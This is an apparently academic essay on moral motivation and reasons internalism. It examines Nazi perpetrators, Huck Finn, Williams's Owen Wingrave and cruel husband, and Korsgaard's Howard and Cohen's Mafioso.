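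If Browning is right, a man who killed because his comrades did may have thought it wrong, thought it a horrible duty, or made no moral judgement at all. One policeman said that he hadn't given it a thought at the time, and only years later began to consider that he had not done right. If so, he is not a counterexample to internalism.

Another said that he had been cowardly, which sounds more as if he knew at the time that the killing was wrong. But he said this some twenty years later, and may have come to see it only since then. If he did know, he probably had some motivation to refuse, because we usually call people cowards when fear keeps them from doing what some part of them wants to do. The same is true of those who fired to miss, if they did so because they thought the killing wrong. These men had a moral motive that was outweighed by stronger ones, or that they acted on only when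 nobody was looking, and internalism allows for both.

Trapp seems to have come closest to seeing the wrong for what it was, and he wasn't indifferent to it. He spent the day complaining about his orders and "weeping like a child", and his driver remembered him asking for mercy on the Germans if anyone ever avenged this Jewish business on earth. But he also said that orders were orders. Perhaps he thought he had a duty to obey, or was afraid for his career.

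To refute unconditional internalism, we would need a man who still judged the killings wrong after he had lost all motivation to avoid them. Some of the men who were horrified at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads and for what the battalion called "Jew hunts", searches for people who had fled to the forests. Habit and vodka may have destroyed their motivation and left their judgement intact. But they may also have stopped judging the killings wrong, or they may never have judged them wrong and only felt sick. We can't tell from the testimony which of these is true.

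### How morality went wrong

In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) try to explain how grown men with a normal upbringing could fail to see that it is wrong to shoot children, while still thinking of themselves as principled. They start from Barbara Herman's work on Kant. A principle such as respect for persons can't guide someone who has no idea what respect involves or which situations call for it. People learn these things from their society. Pauer-Studer and Velleman call this the social articulation of morality, and they argue that it became distorted in the Third Reich, while the abstract principles could stay much as they were.

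Pauer-Studer and Velleman take their evidence from letters and diaries written at the time, which avoids some of the problems with statements to a prosecutor. Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist in a killing unit on the Russian front, wrote home that the sight of dead women and children was "not very cheering". But he believed that Germans were fighting for their survival as a people against a Jewish enemy. So he treated his qualms as a weakness he could overcome by getting used to the killing, and he reassured his family that he was "not shooting immoderately". Pauer-Studer and Velleman see a resemblance to Aristotle's idea that virtue is a mean between extremes. Kretschmer rejected sadism at one extreme, and at the other he mistook his own conscience for softness.

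Johann Paul Kremer was a doctor at Auschwitz for three months and attended fourteen gassings, with more than 10,000 victims. He dismissed Nazi racial science as nonsense in his diary, so fear of criticising the regime can't explain why he never called the gassings a crime there. He did find them horrible, and wrote that Dante's *Inferno* seemed almost a comedy in comparison. Doctors at the camp described choosing victims as a kind of triage. Pauer-Studer and Velleman suggest that Kremer applied the standards of his profession, and that these silenced the moral considerations.

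Felix Landau, who shot prisoners in the Lvov district, regarded the shootings as a job, though he had wanted a different one. He wondered what his victims were hoping for as they dug their own graves. "Strange, I am completely unmoved", he wrote. "No pity, nothing."

Landau is a doubtful example of the person externalists are looking for, because he notes a lack of pity, which is a feeling, and doesn't say that the shootings were wrong. He comes nearest to saying so when he writes that he has little inclination to shoot defenceless people and would much prefer honest combat. If that reluctance expressed a moral judgement, the judgement came with at least a slight motivation.

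Kremer is harder to place. As with Garrard's torturer, the word "silenced" leaves it open whether he was blind or indifferent.

Herman herself doubts that people in Nazi Germany were so badly placed. She told Pauer-Studer and Velleman that Germans had a richer culture available to them that could raise doubts about what the regime taught. Browning makes a similar point about the battalion, whose middle-aged members knew the moral norms of Germany before the Nazis. Someone can know a norm and no longer accept it, or not see that it applies to the people in front of him. But it is harder to believe that these men were wholly blind than to believe it of someone who had never known any other morality.

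### Responsibility for what one cannot see

Suppose some of the killers really couldn't see that what they were doing was wrong. In *Ethics Is Hard*, Harman (2019) reports that a number of philosophers would excuse a person who does wrong by acting on a false moral view, if she has thought about morality a reasonable amount. Pauer-Studer and Velleman leave open whether the killers should be excused. They concede that their account may seem to excuse them, but object to letting the wish to blame the right people decide which historical explanation we choose.

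In his 1998 paper on the Third Reich, Scarre discusses the view of Goldhagen and others that Germans had inherited a false picture of the Jews. He argues that, to the extent that Germans were deceived by this ideology, they are a striking example of Thomas Nagel's paradox of moral luck. Roughly, the paradox is that people are responsible only for what they do, but their actions depend on much that is not their doing, such as being born in a particular country at a particular time. If we subtract everything that came from outside, nothing seems to be left to hold them responsible for. Scarre's *Excusing the inexcusable* (2005) returns to ideologically motivated wrongdoing, and its themes include ignorance, culture and open-mindedness.

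Open-mindedness seems especially relevant to the battalion. Almost everyone in Buchmann's company knew what he thought of the killings. When he explained himself after the war, he mentioned that he had known many Jews through his business. Not all of his men had that advantage, but they had his example. A policeman who watched his own lieutenant refuse and never wondered why has less of an excuse than someone who never met a dissenter.

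Even if a man is to blame for his moral blindness, he still doesn't see that he is doing wrong, so he can't serve as an example of someone who knows this and doesn't care.

### Himmler's sympathies

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses people whose consciences told them to do terrible things while their feelings pulled the other way, whereas so far moral judgement has seemed to be what ought to have held people back. He calls a morality "bad" if he deeply disapproves of its principles. Someone can hold such principles sincerely and find them as hard to live up to as good ones. He uses "sympathy" for fellow-feeling of any kind, such as pity for someone in pain. Sympathy can lead a person to help, or to think that she ought to, but it isn't itself a judgement about what she ought to do.

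Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the concentration camps, as an example of someone whose bad morality defeats his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised men who had seen a thousand corpses lying side by side and "remained decent fellows". Bennett takes him to mean that the weak get rid of their sympathies, while the strong keep them but act against them. Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to a division in his mind.

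This may be too generous. Hannah Arendt, whom Pauer-Studer and Velleman quote, thought Himmler's trick for dealing with pity was to turn it on oneself. A killer could then dwell on the horrible things he had to watch and forget those he did. According to one SS commander's post-war testimony, Himmler asked a subordinate to consider other methods of killing after watching a shooting in Minsk. He seems to have wanted to spare the shooters, which fits Arendt's view better than Bennett's.

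Himmler did what he thought right, so internalists have nothing to explain. If he pitied his victims, he responded to their suffering without counting it as a reason to stop.

### Huck's bad conscience

In Bennett's other main example, sympathy wins. Huckleberry Finn, the boy narrator of Mark Twain's novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him, because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He is even more shocked when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and the only one he has now. Huck feels sick but keeps going. When two men hunting for runaways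 ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says "He's white" and goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong.

Huck is weak-willed in the ordinary sense. He believes he ought to turn Jim in and is motivated enough to set out in the canoe to do it, but then he does the opposite. As with the cowardly policeman, this is compatible with internalism, although here we are glad that he didn't act on his moral belief.

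Bennett points out that Huck has arguments for obeying his conscience and turning Jim in, but only a feeling that weakens his resolve to do it. He never considers that slavery might be wrong, or that nobody can steal a man because nobody can own one. Afterwards he decides that morality is more trouble than it is worth and that he will do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks Huck should instead have used his sympathies to check his principles, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War led him to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

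Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. Huck has spent a long time hearing about Jim's hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, though he would never put it that way. According to Arpaly, this is why he can't turn Jim in. Jim's humanity is a moral reason to help him, and Huck acts for that reason without recognising it as moral. Arpaly would think less of a boy who let Jim go out of squeamishness.

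Bennett is right about what Huck says to himself, but people often act for reasons they don't put into words. Huck's resolve weakens just when Jim speaks of their friendship, and he feels sick when Jim calls him the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. This supports Arpaly, because a boy who simply hated unpleasantness would have no special trouble at those points. But a friend might respond to these things without seeing that Jim has a right to be free, and Huck's horror at the plan to steal the children suggests that he doesn't see it. He may be responding to a moral reason, but only in part.

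If Arpaly is even roughly right, a person can be moved by a moral reason without grasping that it is one. This is compatible with internalism, since internalists needn't claim that all moral motivation comes from judgement. But it complicates McDowell's picture of the kind person, who is moved by what she sees. Huck also sees something important about Jim and is moved by it, yet his considered judgement is that he ought to betray Jim, so his moral opinions are a poor guide to how much he has understood.

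The same may be true of some of the men who didn't shoot at Józefów. Huck says that he wasn't "man enough" to give Jim up. Policemen who dropped out said they were "too weak" to kill, and one recalled that in his officers' eyes he was "no man". Browning suggests that claiming weakness was tactful, because it didn't imply that they were better than their comrades. No doubt some of them knew that they were refusing to commit murder and kept it to themselves, but others may have believed what they said. One man who shot an old woman in his first round and could not go on put it down to his nerves.

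## Williams on Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband

Felix Landau wrote that he felt no pity for the people he shot. Most of us would still say that he had an overwhelming reason not to shoot them. On the view Bernard Williams defends in *Internal and external reasons*, Landau had a reason to stop if something he cared about could have led him to stop, had he thought it through. He may have had such a motive, since he had little inclination to shoot defenceless people. But if nothing he cared about could have led him to stop, he had no reason to, however terrible it was that he went on.

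On the same view, Huck Finn may well have had a reason to protect Jim that he couldn't have put into words. His loyalty to Jim is one of his motives, even if he thinks it a weakness.

### What people have to reason from

Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, holds that someone has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has". These motivations make up the person's subjective motivational set, or S, which includes loyalties and habits of feeling as well as desires, none of which has to be selfish.

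He needn't have taken that route, or even noticed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* stresses that this is officially only a necessary condition, so Williams is not committed to saying that every motive gives a person a reason.

The man who mistakes petrol for gin shows what "sound" rules out. We can say that he wants to drink what is in the bottle, but only because he falsely believes it is gin. Or we can say that he wants gin and wrongly believes that drinking from this bottle will get him some. Either way, once we correct the belief, nothing leads him to drink.

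Williams resists saying that the man had a reason to drink the petrol, because he wants an account of what it is rational for people to do as well as why they do it. He sees some temptation to say it, since if the man drinks the petrol, his wish for gin and his belief that it is gin explain why, just as they would if the belief were true.

Williams takes deliberation to cover much more than finding means to an end. He thinks that merely discovering that one thing will cause another is not practical reasoning. A woman with a free Saturday deliberates when she looks for the cheapest or most pleasant way to do something she wants to do, or works out that she can see her brother and still finish the garden if she sees him first. She also deliberates when she decides which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, and when she tries to think what would make for an entertaining evening.

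She can also use her imagination. If she pictures in detail what moving to the coast would involve, she may stop wanting to move or find that she wants something she had never considered. So her motivational set can change as she deliberates.

Imagination matters a lot in working out what cruel people have reason to do. A father who mocks his son's stammer may never have pictured what meals at home are like for the boy. If picturing it would make him want to stop, he already has a reason to stop and has been blind to it.

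But Williams thinks there are limits to where deliberation can lead a person. He considers someone who needs medicine and has no interest in his health. If this lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief, and deliberation would not remove it, Williams accepts that the person has no reason to take the medicine. He adds that we will seldom think we know this about anyone. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we may well be thinking that at some level he must want to be well.

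### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires him to be one too. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join, and still saying so after learning that nothing in his motivational set could lead him to do it. They would then be claiming that he has an external reason, one that doesn't depend on his motivations.

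Williams argues against external reasons roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for action, then someone could act for that reason, and it would help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason cannot explain an action by itself. If there is a reason for Owen to join the army, it was there all the time that he had no motivation to join, so something more must happen before he enlists.
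3. The best candidate is a belief. Owen might come to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to join. Williams grants that this belief would motivate him. But Owen would then be a man who cares about family honour, and he would have an internal reason.
4. So the defender of external reasons has to explain how Owen could come to believe this in the first place. It isn't enough for his relatives to sweep him away with a moving speech. He must acquire the new motivation because he has come to believe that he has the reason, and he must come to believe it by thinking about the matter correctly. The family's claim therefore implies that if Owen deliberated rationally he would end up motivated to join, whatever his motivations were at the start.
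5. But nothing in his present motivations leads in that direction, so he has nothing to deliberate from. If he did have something, his reason would have been internal all along.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else, for example that it would be better if Owen joined the army. He thinks people who seem to make such claims are often just being optimistic about what the other person cares about. If they have given up that hope and still suggest that Owen is irrational, Williams calls this "bluff".

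One might reply that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so Owen's new belief could move him without help from his old motives. Williams answers that we still don't know what Owen would be believing. If the belief is that he would want to join after deliberating rationally, nobody has yet shown how it could be true.

In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Finlay (2009) calls the argument, as philosophers usually read it, "perplexingly weak". The claim that a reason could motivate someone might mean that it would motivate him if he were ideally rational. Many philosophers regard this as a platitude, but it doesn't help Williams, because an ideally rational person might care about things that the actual person doesn't. (Christine Korsgaard similarly objects that Williams assumes reason has no bearing on which motives to have.) The claim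 might instead mean that the reason would motivate him if he deliberated soundly from his existing motives. But then, as Russ Shafer-Landau complains, Williams is assuming what the two sides disagree about. Jay Wallace also questions whether deliberation must start from an existing motive, since he sees no general reason to think that reflection couldn't produce a new one by itself.

Finlay tries to rescue the argument by starting from the concept of a reason. On this reading, believing that a fact is a reason for you to act is the same as believing that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. An external reason would then have to explain an action you wouldn't take even if you deliberated soundly.

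This is neat, but people probably don't mean anything like it when they talk about reasons. Williams says that the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to join the army. He uses this against defenders of external reasons, who seem to need the family to mean just that. But it looks equally awkward for Finlay's version of Williams, since the family are telling Owen what he must do because of his ancestry, and don't seem to be explaining what he would do under any conditions. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero is also unpersuaded by more recent arguments for internalism, which appeal to how we reason with other people or to an analogy with reasons for belief.

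Owen's case is also an easy one for Williams, because most readers side with Owen. We don't much mind hearing that he has no reason to join the army. It is harder to accept the same verdict when the person who doesn't care is in the wrong.

### The husband who does not care

Williams discusses such a person in the later paper. He imagines telling a man who treats his wife badly that he has a reason to be nicer to her. When the man asks what reason, Williams answers, "Because she is your wife," and the man says he doesn't care. Williams tries other considerations, but none of them moves him. The man is not mistaken about the facts, and no sound deliberation from anything he cares about would lead him to treat her better.

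Williams is willing to call the cruel husband selfish and brutal, and to say that it would be better if he were nicer to his wife. He only refuses to say that the man has a reason to be nicer.

Calling a man brutal is a different kind of criticism from telling him that he has a reason to stop. We judge whether he is brutal by how he treats people. If he shrugs when we call him brutal, the description is no less accurate, and his shrug may even help to confirm it. But if we tell him that he has a reason to stop, we seem to be saying that he has overlooked something or failed to think it through, and in this case he hasn't. In the earlier paper, Williams similarly says that the trouble with people who care only about themselves is not characteristically that they are irrational.

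On Williams's view, if nothing we could say would move the husband to treat his wife better, he has no reason to do so. There is then no reason for him to grasp and ignore, or to be blind to, though he may know exactly how miserable his wife is.

The husband might still agree that he ought to treat his wife better, because Williams makes no assumption about how "he has a reason to" is related to "he ought to". If he sincerely thought so but had no motivation at all to do it, unconditional motivational internalism would be false, though Williams could still be right about reasons. But in the story the man says only that he doesn't care, so we can't tell whether he thinks he is doing wrong.

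Other husbands might behave the same way despite having a reason to stop. One is morally blind to that reason because he has never imagined what his wife's evenings are like, though he would be ashamed if he did. Another knows he has a reason and resolves every morning to do better, but is drunk by evening. These men differ from the hard case in what would happen if they thought clearly, and their wives are not in a good position to find that out.

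### Blame

Most people would blame the hard case too, and blame seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. Williams sees the difficulty, and the legal philosopher John Gardner quotes him as writing that "we can blame a man (we may think) for neglecting his wife" even if he has no motivation to be concerned about her. If blaming him requires that he had a reason, that reason seems to be an external one.

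Gardner counts Williams among sceptics about the standards people apply when they blame someone. Some deny that any standards exist independently of what the blamed person accepts, but this hardly fits Williams, who calls the husband brutal. Others deny only that such standards can justify blame, which is closer to Williams's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests separating moral demands from reasons. Suppose a bank robber would achieve nothing he cares about by not robbing banks. He may still be under a moral demand not to rob them, even though he has no reason to comply. The demand would rest on other people's reasons for wanting no bank robberies. In the husband's case, it would rest on our concern for his wife.

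Williams himself answers that blame can work proleptically, meaning that we treat someone as already having a reason in the hope that this will give him one. In *Blame Without Reasons*, Ng (2022) therefore describes Williams as qualifying the link between blame and reasons rather than giving it up.

Suppose the husband cares nothing for his wife but wants his sister to respect him. His sister tells him that he had every reason to come home when his wife was ill. When his sister says this, his wife's illness is not in itself a reason for him. But because he wants his sister's respect and now knows what she expects of him, he may begin to treat the illness as a reason.

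A man who comes home only to keep his sister's good opinion is still not moved by his wife's illness, though, and would presumably stay out if he could do it in secret. For blame to do what Williams wants, the man has to go from caring about his sister's opinion to caring about how he treats his wife. This probably happens, and children may acquire much of their morality this way. But it looks rather like what happens to Owen if his relatives' speeches sweep him into the army, which Williams didn't count as coming to see a reason. Williams can reply that he is only explaining what blame does, and isn't claiming that the sister's remark was true.

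It is also unclear how many people are as hard as this husband. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bank robber very probably wants to belong to society and to be loved and admired. If so, sound deliberation from those desires could probably lead him to decide against robbing banks, and nearly everyone may have the reasons that a sensible morality says they have. Some of these, though, would be reasons to protect one's own standing, like the husband's reason to please his sister.

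In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley takes up another of Williams's ideas, that what someone would conclude by sound deliberation can be indeterminate. A man's attitudes may allow him to reason soundly to any of several conclusions, some of which give his wife's unhappiness more weight than others. Many real husbands are probably like this. If there is no fact about which conclusion such a man would reach, telling him that he has a strong reason to be kinder isn't plainly false, and telling him so might help make it true.

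That leaves the man who doesn't want anyone's respect. Williams thinks we regard people like him as hopeless or dangerous, and stop blaming them. We do often give up reproaching them. But a woman who has left such a man may blame him for the rest of her life without any hope of improving him, and it is hard to believe she is mistaken.

### McDowell on conversion

In *Might there be external reasons?*, McDowell (1995) accepts that sound deliberation may never bring someone like the husband to care, but he doesn't think this settles what reasons the man has. As Finlay reports the objection, a person may come to respond to reasons through conversion rather than sound reasoning.

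Something like this happens outside morality. A woman who hears only scraping in string quartets may come to love them after a year of living with a cellist, though nobody could have argued her into it from the music she liked before. She will probably say that the quartets were always worth listening to and that she couldn't hear it. A converted husband might say that his wife's misery had always been a reason to treat her better and that he hadn't seen it. If he is right, he was morally blind to a reason he already had.

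Williams conceded to McDowell that it had been a mistake to make so much of the word "irrational", since a defender of external reasons can say that the husband lacks virtue without accusing him of irrationality. But Williams still insisted that when we talk about someone's reasons, we should be saying something special about that person, and not just applying a general judgement about how people ought to be.

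McDowell could answer that the statement is about this man in particular because he is the one making his wife miserable. Williams needs a further argument to show that it is also about the man's psychology. He might point out that a person's reasons often depend on his failings. A patient man could stay and talk an argument through, while a man who knows that he lashes out has a reason to leave the house. This is true, but it shows only that our reasons depend on what we are like. Williams needs more than that, because the man who lashes out may have a reason to leave whether or not he cares about hurting anyone.

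Williams and McDowell are closer than they seem, because in *Internal and external reasons* Williams draws no sharp line between reasoning and conversion. Suppose the husband changes after he remembers how his father used to speak to his mother. Williams could count this as imaginative deliberation from something the man already felt, and say that he had an internal reason all along. They disagree about a conversion that doesn't depend on anything he cared about before. McDowell can say that the man has come to see a reason that was always there, while for Williams he has become a different sort of man, with a reason he didn't have before.

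### Scanlon on the defect in the husband

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), questions whether Williams is entitled to criticize the husband in words such as "inconsiderate." To use that word is to accuse the husband of failing to respond to something he ought to respond to. If his wife's feelings give him no reason to do anything, it is hard to see how ignoring them could be a defect in him.

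A defender of Williams can say that people have many defects they have no reason to correct. A man who sings out of tune is a bad singer, even if he has no reason to take lessons. But being inconsiderate, unlike singing out of tune, is a way of disregarding something. Scanlon seems right about "inconsiderate", but less clearly right about "brutal", which may just describe what a person does to others and how little it troubles him.

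Scanlon's other argument starts from the critic's own case. If the critic thinks that his wife's illness is a reason for him to go home, he takes it to be a reason for anyone in his position, not one he has only because he happens to care about her. So he seems committed to saying that the cruel husband has the same reason.

Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, offers a reply to this argument on Williams's behalf. He argues that Williams, at least by the end of his career, can't have been proposing a rule about what people should count as a reason when they deliberate, which is how Scanlon and many others read him. Under such a rule, someone who believed that every human being deserves equal consideration would have to check his own motives before concluding that he had a reason to act on that belief. Williams criticised people who attend to their own generosity instead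 of what others need, and called this moral self-indulgence.

According to Queloz, our motivations show themselves in what strikes us as a reason, without our having to think about them. Our eyes likewise let us see without appearing in what we see. The kind husband thinks only that his wife is ill. It takes an outside observer to add that this thought moves him because of what he cares about, and that it fails to move the cruel husband because he cares about different things. Queloz calls this outside view the ethnographic stance, after the ethnographer who learns to think as the people around her do without adopting their reasons as her own. Williams later compared it to the stance of an adviser who takes the words "If I were you" seriously.

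Queloz's account deals with the step from how a reason seems to the kind husband to what makes it a reason for him. But Queloz also concedes a lot to Scanlon by holding that when we are deliberating, rather than looking on, it is true that some reasons don't depend on anyone's motivations. A neighbour who tells the cruel husband that he has a reason to stop may be speaking as someone for whom the wife's misery counts. An adviser who really imagined being the husband would find no such reason. Williams thinks that statements about a man's reasons should be made from the adviser's point of view, but the neighbour could accept Queloz's account and still disagree.

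Queloz also suggests that understanding other people's motives can help us decide whether to dismiss their view of their own reasons as confused or to respect it as the expression of motives unlike ours. This fits Owen Wingrave well, since his family would have done better to ask what he cared about. But we can understand why the husband isn't moved by his wife's unhappiness, and find nothing confused in what he says, without respecting his view.

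## Korsgaard on Howard's injections and the Mafioso

Williams denied that the cruel husband has a reason to be kinder to his wife, and McDowell thought he might have one that he can't see. Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who develops Kant's ethics, allows that a man could see the reason, make no mistake about the facts, and still not be moved. She counts this as a failure of rationality.

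### Two doubts about reason

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard distinguishes two doubts about whether reason can direct what people do. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason gives us any substantive guidance. Hume thought our desires set our ends and reason only finds the means. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason can move anyone who doesn't already have a suitable desire.

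The two doubts look independent. Suppose someone proved that reason requires the landlord to return the deposit. A follower of Hume might accept the proof and still ask how it could motivate him to return the money if he wants to spend it on a holiday.

Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism has no independent force. She accepts an internalism requirement, which Paul Russell quotes in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, that claims of practical reason "must be capable of motivating rational persons". This doesn't imply that a reason will move everyone who has it, because nobody is rational all the time. Rage, grief and illness can all stop a person from being moved by a reason she knows she has.

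So the landlord's indifference doesn't prove that he has no reason to pay, since he may have one and be failing to respond to it. A sceptic would have to show that the supposed reason wouldn't move even a rational landlord. Korsgaard thinks the only way to show this is to argue that reason doesn't require him to pay, which is content scepticism again.

She supports this with a comparison to belief. A mother may accept every piece of evidence that her son stole the money and still not believe that he did. We would conclude that she isn't thinking straight, not that the evidence was bad, and we wouldn't ask for a special mechanism to make clear-thinking people believe what the evidence shows.

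The requirement is a form of reasons internalism in which the "suitable condition" is rationality. It differs from Williams's form in what a person can reason from. Korsgaard objects that Williams assumes, without argument, that a motivational set contains only ends and desires. If every rational being's set also includes a capacity to respond to reason itself, even the cruel husband could have a reason to be kinder that doesn't depend on anything he wants. Korsgaard's argument leaves this possibility open but doesn't show that he has such a reason.

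### Howard

Hume allowed that an action can be unreasonable in a loose sense when it rests on a false belief about what exists or what causes what, as when a man drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin. Korsgaard thinks Hume overlooked what she calls true irrationality, which is recognising a reason and failing to respond to it. This can happen even when the reason is only that an act would get the person something they want. Korsgaard imagines a creature that is good at working out causes and effects, so it can tell which acts would achieve its ends, but knowing this never motivates it.

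Howard, in Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), is a more human example. He is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. Korsgaard stipulates that without this horror he would have the treatment, that he doesn't secretly want to die young, and that he hasn't miscalculated. He admits that he would be better off putting up with the needles and living longer.

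Howard clearly recognizes his reason to have the injections, and he is probably not indifferent to it, since he would have them if they didn't horrify him. He seems to want to live all along, but his dread outweighs that wish or keeps him from acting on it. He is weak-willed in the ordinary sense, and even unconditional motivational internalism allows for weak-willed people. Only the imaginary creature has no motivation at all to do what it knows would serve its ends.

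Korsgaard uses Howard mainly against Humeans. Most philosophers find it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and think the difficulties start with morality or prudence. Korsgaard replies that Hume can't explain even the requirement to take the means to our ends. On his view, as she reads it, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and what he does shows what he wants most. Howard avoids the needles, so avoiding them must be his end, and he takes an effective means to it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Korsgaard 03* (2018), she writes that if prudence isn't a rational requirement, "there is no irrationality in the case". By the same reasoning, nobody could ever fail to take the means to his ends. A principle that nobody can violate can't guide anyone, so Hume hasn't described a requirement of reason.

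*Korsgaard 03* answers that Howard's fear gives him a reason to avoid the needle, while the desires this fear frustrates give him reasons to get rid of it, for example through therapy. This is sensible advice, but it implies that Howard acts rationally when he walks out of the clinic, which is what seemed wrong.

Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, gives a better answer by measuring desires in two ways. What Howard does depends on how strongly each desire pulls him when he decides, and a desire pulls harder when he can see its object or vividly imagine it. The needle is close and easy to picture, while being happy at sixty is not. What it is rational for Howard to do depends instead on the standing strength of his desires, which a needle in the room doesn't change. Similarly, a man giving up smoking may want to quit more than he wants to smoke, and so stay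 away from smoky bars, but light a cigarette if he finds himself in one.

Korsgaard had considered a similar reply. She objected that, on this reply, people should pursue what they "really want" even when they are about to pursue something else, and that this is already a further requirement of reason. Sinhababu sees no reason why Humeans must identify the rational act with the one a person actually performs. They have to do this only if they argue for their view from the premise that it can't be rational to do something unless one is most motivated to do it. He advises them to drop the premise and argue instead that their theory fits our judgements about who is being irrational.

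This account fits Howard, but it doesn't make the landlord irrational if his standing desires favour the holiday as much as his passing ones do. Howard is irrational because he wants something more than he wants to avoid needles, but a cruel or greedy man may want nothing that decency would get him. So we can agree with Korsgaard about Howard without agreeing that moral indifference is irrational. To show that it is irrational, she needs some ends that reason requires of everyone, and she does argue that we couldn't be required to take the means to our ends unless some ends were required too.

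### Flames without heat

Russell thinks motivational scepticism survives Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard can point to rage or grief to explain why reasons sometimes fail to move people. When reasons do move someone, she says only that the person was rational and that no special mechanism is needed.

Russell compares this to a claim that cold flames can set things on fire. If we ask how, we are told that flames must ignite flammable things, or else the things wouldn't be flammable, and that anything a flame fails to ignite was probably damp. This doesn't explain how anything catches fire without heat. Humeans can at least offer desire as the heat. Russell adds that the comparison with belief is weakest just where Korsgaard needs it, since coming to believe something doesn't set the body in motion. He also accuses her of begging the question by assuming that whatever reason requires must be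 able to move rational people, when the sceptic suspects that some requirements of reason might move nobody.

This last charge doesn't affect Korsgaard's reply to Williams, who accepts that reasons must be able to move people. Against him, she only needs to show that a reason may fail to move someone because they aren't being rational. Humeans also have to explain why the creature that is good at causes and effects may have a desire, know how to satisfy it, and still do nothing. Something has to carry the motivation from the end to the means, and it isn't obvious that another desire would help. But Russell is right that Korsgaard hasn't said where the motivation comes from when there is no desire to start with. She later acknowledged that the 1986 paper may give the impression of settling the matter by stipulation.

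Korsgaard's internalism can therefore allow for the bribed official, who knows he is doing wrong and has no motivation to stop. If morality is a requirement of reason, he is truly irrational. But his case is harder for her than Howard's. She grants that "he was irrational" doesn't fully explain such a failure, and that we can usually say what got in the way. For Howard, it was his horror of injections. The official is calm and well, and nothing seems to get in his way except that he doesn't care.

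### Practical identity

Korsgaard tries to say what reason requires, and why, in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, published as a book in 1996. She starts from the question "Why should I be moral?" as someone might ask it when morality demands a great deal of her, perhaps her life. That person may be quite sure that the rightness of an act is reason enough to do it. She may want an account of rightness that won't destroy this conviction once she understands it, rather than proof that morality is in her interest.

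Korsgaard's answer relies on our ability to step back from our desires. A nurse at the end of a long shift badly wants to go home, but she can ask whether that desire is a reason to leave a patient who is bleeding. To answer, she needs a principle, and Korsgaard thinks she gets it from her practical identity, a description of herself under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Such descriptions may include "nurse", "mother", "friend" and "Catholic". If she walked out on the patient, she would no longer be the person she takes herself to be. According to Korsgaard, obligations come from what our identities forbid.

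Most of these identities are optional (a nurse can retrain as an accountant), but Korsgaard argues that our identity as human beings is not. Humans need reasons in order to act, and without some practical identity we would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. So someone who treats any of her identities as a source of reasons implicitly values her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, and that nobody can consistently value her own humanity while giving no weight to other people's. If this argument works, a moral identity underlies all the others and everyone has moral obligations.

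The last step is probably the hardest to accept. An egoist could grant that his own humanity matters to him and that yours matters to you without seeing why yours should matter to him.

### The Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher who commented on the lectures, imagined an idealised Mafioso who doesn't think that suffering is in itself a reason to relieve it, or that a promise is in itself a reason to keep it. The Mafioso lives instead by a code of strength and honour, which matters as much to him as morality does to other people. When the code requires something hideous of him and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because he couldn't back out and remain the man he thinks he is.

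The Mafioso seems to have an obligation of the kind Korsgaard describes, except that it is an obligation to do wrong. He isn't morally indifferent, at least by his own standards. Like Himmler, he does what he thinks he must and has to overcome his reluctance to do it. Cohen argues that the Mafioso's sense of who he is can motivate him just as well when what he has to do is murder.

Cohen also doubts that wrongdoing has to threaten anyone's identity. Matthew Downing reports Cohen's objection that something he regards as wrong may be typical of him. The landlord could say the same if he had been keeping deposits for years. Downing thinks the two philosophers mean different things by "identity". For Cohen it is a matter of loyalty to principles or to particular people, while for Korsgaard it is something like one's identity as a free and rational agent. Korsgaard may need this second sense,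 but then the argument about humanity, rather than the landlord's opinion of himself, has to show that his identity is at stake when he keeps the money.

In her reply, Korsgaard concedes that in a sense the Mafioso really is obligated to follow his code, since he has endorsed it and she thinks endorsement is what creates obligations. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon, because the rule of reflection is to go on until we reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the Mafioso asked why it matters that he should be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would commit him to the value of everyone's humanity, and he would have to give up being a Mafioso. So his obligation to leave that life goes deeper than his obligation to the code.

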